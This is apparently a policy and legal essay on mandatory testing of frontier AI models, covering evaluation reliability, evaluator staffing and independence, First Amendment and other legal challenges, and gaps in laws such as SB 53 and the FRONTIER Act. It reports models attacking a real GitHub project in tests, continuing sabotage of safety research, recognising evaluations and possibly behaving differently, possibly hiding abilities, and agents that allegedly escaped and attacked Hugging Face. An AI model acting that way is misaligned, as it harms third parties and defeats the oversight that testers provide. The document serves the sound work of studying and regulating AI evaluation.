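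These figures show that a dangerous-capability test can itself be dangerous. They do not measure how often a released product would misbehave, since the public versions have safeguards and the test conditions were unusually permissive. In its October account of the incident, UK AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes them safer but less like a real attack, in which an agent would normally have the internet.

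Investigators then replayed the scenario in simulation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic restarted the models from a particular point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% measures how often the model began the attack once it had already reached a tempting situation, while the original 21% also includes the chance of getting there. A law that set a maximum failure rate would therefore have to specify where the test starts.

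UK AISI had seen a similar effect when testing for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant in an AI company and has opportunities to undermine safety research. In later tests, AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would carry on. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advised caution because its tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognised the tests.

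### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters legally because a test is supposed to predict how a model will behave in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The 96% figure does not measure how often the model changed its behaviour. In its own audits, Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, this evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it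 made the model look better or worse.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, it will misbehave in 0.2% of them, and testers who run 300 trials have a 55% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 4.5% of them, more than 20 times the rate in testing.

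Models seem more likely to mention a possible evaluation during tests than in real use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that six models in an OpenAI study wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent, they did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined.

But a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about what was being tested. To the company's surprise, they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One possible reason is that models treat a warning in an artificial exercise as an obstacle they are meant to overcome. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores may be useful for ranking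 models even if they are a poor estimate of how often any one model will misbehave. That supports rules that compare a new model with an older one more than rules that set a fixed pass mark.

The July incident led to a similar dispute. UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on why newer models behaved better. Either better training or a greater tendency to recognise the test could explain the improvement. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would need to know the cause, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

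Mythos 5's own reasoning was also an unreliable guide. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation.

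One response is to give evaluators access to the model's internals. They can then look for signs that the model suspects a test without saying so, weaken that internal signal, and check whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without such access, outside testers may soon struggle to verify claims about whether a developer can control its model. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Ivanov, Apollo was already unable to properly assess that model's alignment, partly because of evaluation awareness.

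### Tests that models outgrow

Tests of ability have a different weakness, which is that they become less informative as models solve more of them. METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

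The measurement gets less precise when a model can do nearly every task in the test. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its updated task set included relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April, METR's 95% confidence interval for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a law required extra safeguards above 40 hours, a result like that would not show whether the model was over the threshold.

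METR's November update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human graders can score such work, but they are slower than a computer and may disagree with each other. A developer could also dispute a human grader's score in court more easily than the result of an automatic check.

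UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. An OpenAI model solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The result shows that the model can break into that network, which had no human defenders, but the upper limit of its ability remains unknown.

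### Should the law wait for better science?

These weaknesses support a serious objection to mandatory testing. If a law requires a specific test today, developers may have to keep running it long after it stops being useful, and the public may treat a pass as proof of safety. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma".

The objection is strongest against a law that makes release depend on a score. It is much weaker against a law that only requires tests, partly because waiting for better science would not solve every problem. Better science can produce more realistic trials, and might eventually let researchers verify a model by inspecting its internals, but it will never make 300 clean trials enough to rule out a one-in-a-million failure. Waiting would also let companies keep deciding which evidence the government and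 the public see.

A law could instead require a process rather than a score, specifying which version a developer must test, how much effort the testers must make, and which results the developer must report. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, it took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A process rule could have required a retest before release, but the retest could have missed another jailbreak, and the rule would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model after a bad result.

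Another option is to combine tests with monitoring after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. The institute still considers pre-deployment tests necessary, but wants developers to rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

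Monitoring also provides a larger sample than testing. A model that handles a million tasks a day completes 3 million in three days, far more than most testers could run. However, a monitor that reports no failures is evidence of safety only if it would have detected one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Monitoring also finds some failures only after they have hurt someone, which is unacceptable if the first failure could be a biological attack. It barely works for open models, because the developer cannot see how other people use their copies.

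Legislators could also let an agency update the tests and thresholds by regulation, as the EU does with its compute threshold. This avoids passing a new law whenever models improve, but agencies are slow too. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold during an 18-month rulemaking. An agency also cannot set a sensible threshold for something that nobody knows how to measure, such as a model's willingness to deceive its testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a faster mechanism, in which each finding lists the conditions under which it holds and expires automatically when one of them changes. This would remove outdated assurances quickly, but replacing them would still require new evaluations.

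The law can also treat good and bad results differently. One confirmed break-in proves that a model is capable of one, but a hundred failed attempts may mean only that the testers used the wrong method. A statute could therefore require stronger safeguards or a delay after a bad result without treating a clean result as permission to release. Such a rule would give developers a reason to look less hard for problems, so the law would also need to set a minimum number of trials and hours of attack by experts. A model that could recognise the tests and hide its abilities might still pass them all.

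## Who would carry out the tests

A rule about how many trials to run, or how hard to attack a model, is only useful if the tester is competent. The developer can test its own model while the government checks the results, or a licensed private evaluator or government body can do the testing. The choice affects who pays, what the tester gets to see, and whom victims can sue if the tester misses something.

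| | Developer tests, government checks | Licensed private evaluator tests | Government body tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | SB 53; the EU's Article 55 | The FRONTIER Act's IVOs | UK AISI or CAISI, if access were compulsory |
| Who pays | The developer for tests, the state for checks | The developer | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The law |
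| Access | Complete for company staff; officials see mostly documents | Whatever the law or contract grants | Whatever the law grants, plus classified information |
| Who is liable for a missed danger | The developer | The developer, and possibly the evaluator | The developer, and only rarely the government |

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until May 2026, wants developers to be responsible for safety. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says that companies unable to make their products safe should step aside for people who can. Developer testing costs taxpayers little, and the people who trained a model know it best. But officials can check only what a company puts in its report, unless the state also employs people who can rerun the tests.

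Private evaluators make most sense when there is too much work for officials. FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for government use, relies on private assessors for this reason. Khan doubts that this reasoning applies to AI, because there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could be faster to set up, and they would not depend on fees from the companies they test. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private testers might become reasonable as the number of model versions grows. That number has already grown, with Anthropic alone making at least seven releases in 2026.

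### Liability for a missed danger

A developer would normally remain liable for harm its model causes, whoever tested it, but whether the tester is also liable varies by country. French courts eventually held TÜV Rheinland, the private company that certified the maker of the defective PIP breast implants, liable to patients. In 2017, Germany's highest civil court dismissed a patient's claim against the company over the same implants. An AI evaluator working in several countries could face the same uncertainty.

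Suing a government tester is harder because American law generally protects federal agencies from lawsuits over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), however, the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a polio vaccine to proceed because officials had allegedly ignored mandatory testing rules. A statute that specified exactly which tests CAISI must run would therefore expose it to more lawsuits than one that left the choice to its staff.

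OpenAI proposes keeping developers accountable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. Khan objects that the proposal does not specify who could sue, how much care a developer must take, or whether following the rules would be a defence or only evidence of care.

Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Some limit on liability seems necessary. In American state laws, the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion, so an evaluator held responsible for just 1% of such a loss would owe $10 million, enough to bankrupt a small nonprofit. Complete immunity, though, would give evaluators less reason to be careful.

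### Staff and budgets

CAISI received $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the year's total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan.

The UK government planned to give its institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025), the department that runs it. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced another £120 million. Spread over four years, that would raise the annual budget by half.

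AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, but The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its whole workforce at roughly 100 in May. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI has around 30 people. The European Commission counted more than 125 people in its AI Office in 2025, but that total includes lawyers, economists and administrators. METR and Apollo Research each had dozens of staff.

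These bodies also share some experts. METR works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so adding up all their staff would overstate how many models they could test at once.

Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI, its American counterpart, did. CAISI may have reported some privately, since some of its work is classified. Still, UK AISI has had a more visible effect on American models than CAISI has.

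### How many releases CAISI could test

Twelve is a low count of the frontier releases in 2026. It treats models that came out together as one release and covers only three companies:

- Anthropic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2
- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra
- Google: Gemini 4

Including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could easily double the total.

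Suppose a thorough evaluation needs three people for each of five subjects: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, autonomy, behaviour, and safeguards. If they work for four weeks, roughly the access period that the EU's code recommends, the evaluation takes 60 person-weeks. This assumption is not excessive, given that METR's pilot at Anthropic, which Charnock and colleagues describe, took one person three weeks and covered only some of the company's internal monitoring systems.

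Twelve releases would then require 720 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that is full-time work for about 16 people.

CAISI probably has fewer than that to spare. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in full, and its model adds roughly 30% for further overhead, contracts and computing. At those rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people, about 29 of them technical staff. The institute's plan for a better-funded CAISI devotes about a quarter of technical spending to running evaluations and monitoring the field, and nearly half to developing tests and standards. If CAISI divided its time the same way today, it would have seven or eight people running evaluations, who could supply about 336 person-weeks a year, enough for five or six releases.

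The answer depends heavily on the figure of 60 person-weeks per release. If six of the twelve releases were minor updates needing only ten person-weeks each, the total would fall to 420 person-weeks, which is still too much. CAISI could move people from developing tests to running them, but its tests would soon be obsolete. AI agents might save time, as OpenAI suggests, though the evaluators who investigated its Hugging Face incident found their own agents often unreliable.

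By the same arithmetic, UK AISI could test about 19 releases a year with 100 technical staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for all its assigned tasks. That budget would pay for about 39 people to run evaluations and monitor the field. They could test 28 releases a year if they did nothing else.

Hiring qualified testers would be harder than funding them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that they could easily earn more in the private sector and suggested recruiting them for temporary tours of duty.

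### What happens when the evaluator is late

Seven or eight people would take about eight weeks to complete an evaluation that requires 60 person-weeks of work. With a 30-day deadline, they would finish slightly more than half of it. If two models arrived together, the same team could finish about a quarter of the work on each by the deadline.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer could then release its model without penalty. Khan's comment that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" is almost literally true here. A 30-day extension, a version of the remedy Khan suggests, would give the team just enough time to finish testing one model but not two.

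Removing the deadline would let a queue build up. If twelve models arrived evenly over a year and CAISI could finish only five or six in that time, the last would wait more than a year. Sacks predicted such a queue in August, when he attacked proposals for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences.

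Sacks and Khan worry about opposite results of the same shortage. More staff or fewer full evaluations would help with both. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when an updated model needs retesting. But someone has to decide whether an update is minor before testing it, and the developer has most of the information.

Private evaluators already face shortages of time and access. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests are also getting expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder cyber test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or at least a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation.

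### What an evaluator gets to see

More testers would achieve little if a company only let them question a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues therefore link their four assurance levels to access. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge only a particular system. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI.

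It sets the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor would see more confidential information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and examine the organisation as a whole. The evidence could include the model's internals, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises.

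Charnock and colleagues propose a simpler test of access for embedded assessments. Evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. The company should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell the evaluator. This would make it easier to notice when a company is hiding something, because the company would have to refuse a particular request.

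Both papers accept that companies need to keep some findings secret. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read the report first and remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep editorial control so that the company could not delete a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

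A company and an evaluator will sometimes disagree about whether a passage is sensitive or just embarrassing. Khan's suggestion for public safety reports would also help here. The company would file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and the law would name someone to settle disputes.

Formal access also depends on employees feeling able to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties, which would make interviews with those colleagues much less useful.

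### Too close to the companies, or too hostile?

An evaluator that depends on a company for money has a reason to go easy on it. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR is funded by donations, but it still needs the model access and free usage that companies have given it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the same imbalance.

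A legal right for evaluators to access models would help more than new funding. A company could no longer punish a critical evaluator by refusing it the next model, although it might still hire a more lenient evaluator if the law let it choose.

Some people who worry about human extinction from AI make a harsher criticism. The LessWrong forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, a flagship project of the AI safety community, has ended up helping the AI companies.

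Sacks distrusts evaluators for nearly the opposite reason. He has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Trump administration officials have also been suspicious of many evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters generally favour slowing AI development, so an evaluator who shares their views might be too quick to find danger.

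"Pseudoscience" is a poor description of a test in which a model either breaks into a computer or fails to, but a fairer one of tests that try to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results often reveal little outside the specific setting of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that testing gets less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Both work in AI safety or evaluation, so some people in the field share its opponents' doubts.

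The charge of a shared ideology has some basis in safety groups' funding. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety received nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to effective altruism. But it also reports that METR deliberately moved away from that funder. Shared donors are a reason to check an evaluator's work, but they are weak evidence that a particular result is wrong.

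Government testers also answer to officials with their own interests. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House that month about reports of the order, as his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) shows. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Supporters of the change hope it will bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, and the public cannot check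 for this while the findings stay secret.

### Remedies and their costs

More money for CAISI is the simplest remedy, and it has support in both parties. The president has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to what the Institute for Progress considers the minimum for a useful agency. A House bill would authorise $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. Congress could charge developers instead of taxpayers. If five companies split $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, roughly a third of one percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion a year. A compulsory levy would leave developers less leverage than a fee they negotiate with an evaluator.

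For private evaluators, the remedies mostly try to separate the person who pays from the person who chooses:

| Remedy | Who proposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A clearinghouse that accredits and funds evaluators | Federation of American Scientists | Whoever controls the clearinghouse gains power over every evaluator |
| Independent selection and rotation of auditors | Khan | New auditors must learn the company's systems |
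| Waiting periods before moving between a developer and an auditor | Brundage and colleagues | Fewer qualified people available |
| A body that inspects the auditors | Brundage and colleagues | Another institution competing for the same experts |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since UK AISI and CAISI also test models, but the point holds for most private testing. A clearinghouse could stop a company from seeking out a lenient evaluator. Its governing board would need protection from both the industry and the White House, or it would take on the problems of whichever one appointed it.

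Waiting periods have the most awkward drawback. Khan notes that hardly anyone outside the frontier developers has the necessary expertise, so a new evaluator will almost certainly have to hire from them. A two-year ban on moving from a developer to an auditor would keep out the people with the most current knowledge. A narrower rule could let them join immediately but bar them from assessing their former employer.

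The inspection body proposed by Brundage and colleagues would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, but that threat is credible only if another auditor can take over. If only two firms can assess a frontier model, withdrawing accreditation from one would leave every developer dependent on the other.

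Having two evaluators with different funders run the same test would address the suspicions about money and ideology. If a group that favours slowing AI and a firm that takes industry money found the same dangerous ability, neither side could easily blame bias. But this would double the work for the twelve releases, from 720 person-weeks to 1,440, so it is probably practical only for disputed results.

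Embedded assessment would further increase demand for evaluators. METR has six at Anthropic, and placing six at each of five developers would take 30 people, about as many as CAISI's entire technical staff. Illinois will also need auditors from 2028. These jobs require somewhat different skills, but employers will recruit from much the same small group. A law that takes effect before that group grows will mostly move evaluators from one job to another.

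## Legal objections and gaps in coverage

Even with enough evaluators, a testing law can fail because a court blocks it or because a dangerous model falls outside it. In the United States, companies can challenge such laws under the Constitution's protections for speech, interstate commerce and property. No developer appears to have sued over California's SB 53. The most relevant lawsuit concerns another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data.

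### Forced publication as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. A company can therefore object to a duty to publish its risk assessments. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a judge might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
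- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance it directly without going further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the most lenient. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, and most laws survive it.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over AB 2013 in December 2025. The law asks for facts such as when a developer collected its data and whether it cleaned them, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that these facts help customers compare products, which makes them commercial speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he also warned that xAI might still win once the case developed. The company appealed, and at a hearing on November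 18 the judges seemed sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

A ruling on climate disclosure may matter more for frontier models. On November 9, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but held that requiring them to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about uncertain future conditions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The vote was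 2 to 1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports too, and the dissent could attract further review.

The case did not involve AI, but a system card mixes the same two kinds of statement. It might include a fact about the company's own product, such as "Testers found two universal jailbreaks in 40 hours", and a prediction about what strangers will do with it, such as "The remaining risk of a biological attack is low". A lawsuit against SB 53 would probably challenge the predictions rather than the test results.

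California would have good replies. SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, and in a 2024 case about social media the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already have. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors. But even a strong interest doesn't satisfy strict scrutiny if the state could pursue it without compelling speech. In the climate case, the court pointed out that California could regulate emissions directly, and a judge could similarly tell the state to regulate dangerous models directly.

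The First Amendment may therefore be a greater threat to disclosure laws, which are near the bottom of the scale of legal force, than to a duty to run tests, which regulates what a company does. Keeping the predictions confidential would not reliably solve the problem. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California requirement to report on online risks to children, even though those reports went to the state, not the public.

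Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California, told the publication he expects the state to win. A loss for the state would hurt California most, because Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

### Whether blocking a release is censorship

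American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. A developer could argue that a model is speech, and that a law requiring official permission to release it is therefore a prior restraint.

Courts treat computer code as speech, at least in part. But in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. A regulator who blocks a model because it can break into computers could rely on the same reasoning. That reasoning is harder to apply if the danger is the model's written answers about pathogens. Publishing a model's weights looks more like publishing code than selling access to a chatbot does, so developers who release weights have a stronger free-speech claim than those who sell access.

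Even if releasing a model counts as speech, the government might justify a short delay in an extreme case. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

Procedure would then matter a great deal, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court required a film censor to act quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House, meets the first two conditions by setting deadlines for emergency orders and putting the burden of proof on the Secretary of Commerce. It is weaker on the third, since a provisional order could last up to 45 days before a court could hear anything but a constitutional claim.

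If judges treated releasing a model as speech, a law that required approval but set no deadline for the decision would be much harder to defend. A queue like the one CAISI's staffing implies could then cause constitutional as well as commercial problems.

### Interstate commerce and trade secrets

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. Developers usually sell one version of a model nationwide, so a California testing rule also affects customers in Texas, which critics see as one state governing the whole country.

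The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It let stand California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states produced nearly all the pork Californians ate. The frontier laws are easier to defend because they apply equally to local companies, and several of the largest developers are based in California. Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* notes that a court also dismissed the commerce claims against California's climate disclosure laws. The objection would become serious if two states required conflicting tests, so that no single model could pass both.

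Trade secrets raise a different problem, because they can be property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without compensation. xAI claimed that AB 2013 did this, but Judge Bernal found its argument too general because the company had not shown what was distinctive about its datasets. Bernal left xAI free to return with better evidence. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their dataset summaries without apparent difficulty.

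Older cases suggest how to write a law that is safer from legal challenge. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could not complain about the use of data it had submitted under rules it knew in advance, but could if the government had broken a promise of secrecy. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. Requiring companies to give secrets to an evaluator who must keep them is therefore much safer than publishing them.

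The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this approach. Companies could redact trade secrets from public documents, and assessment reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. If an official thought an IVO report's redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review them, if necessary by reading the full report in private.

### What a president can order without Congress

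In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A president would also need such authority to order every developer to submit to testing. Trump's June order disclaims any licensing power.

Supporters of presidential action can point to existing statutes. President Biden based his 2023 reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. But requiring a test goes well beyond collecting results, and no court ruled on Biden's use of the act before Trump revoked the rule. Export control law can be used to block a model, but it was not written to set up a testing programme.

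The government can also demand tests of models it buys. That power has limits, and courts blocked President Biden's attempt to use it to require vaccination throughout federal contractors' workforces. The Supreme Court also ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic importance. A president can put great pressure on a developer, but a general duty to test almost certainly needs a statute.

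### Where models can escape the test

A law can survive every one of these challenges and still miss a dangerous model.

| Gap | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use before release | Confidential summary of risks every three months | Duty to assess development risks, though lawyers dispute whether it applies before release | Summary every three months, IVO review and possible emergency orders |
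| Open weights | Same report as for any release | Full duties for models with systemic risk | Same report; opening an existing model can require a new one |
| Later modification | New report after a substantial change, as the developer judges it | Duties continue for the original developer | New report after a substantial change, under criteria set by the Under Secretary |
| Less computing | No duties at or below 10^26 operations | Duties above 10^25; the Commission can add smaller models | No duties at or below 10^26 |
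| Smaller developers | Lighter duties up to $500 million in revenue | No exemption from evaluation | Lighter duties below the revenue and spending limits |
| Foreign developers | No exemption, but enforcement is difficult | Covered if they supply the EU market | Covered if they operate in US commerce |
| Selected partners | Counts as deployment, except for development or evaluation | Probably counts if the supply is commercial | Counts as deployment, but publication can wait for security reasons |

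### Internal use and selected partners

California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges serious failures before a model's release. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

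The quarterly summaries required by SB 53 are a slow way to learn about risks from internal use. A model could be used internally for six weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview was, and reach customers before the next summary was due. Kodama and Chen note that a developer can also arrange a different schedule with the state.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by making the IVO assess risks from internal use as well as from release, but staff could use a model before the IVO issued its report. To close this gap, a law would have to require certain tests before anyone outside the testing team used the model. Developers would object that they need to use a model to find its faults. This is a good argument for letting a small group start early, but a weaker one for giving the model to thousands of engineers.

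Releases to partners are a smaller gap because SB 53 and the federal bill both treat giving a model to a third party as deployment. The exception for development and evaluation could still be a problem, since a company might call a bank that tries out an early model a development partner even though the bank mainly wants to use it. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer postpone its public report on a confidential release made for security reasons, if the Under Secretary got the report by the day of the release. Outside researchers would not know about the model during the delay.

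### Open weights and later changes

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). A pre-release test of an open model should therefore measure what the model can do after testers have tried hard to remove those safeguards. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act specifically requires this.

Emergency powers are of little use once a model's weights have been released. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model, and even later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had downloaded the weights a week before the order could keep running them. The European Commission could order a recall, but it would face the same difficulty.

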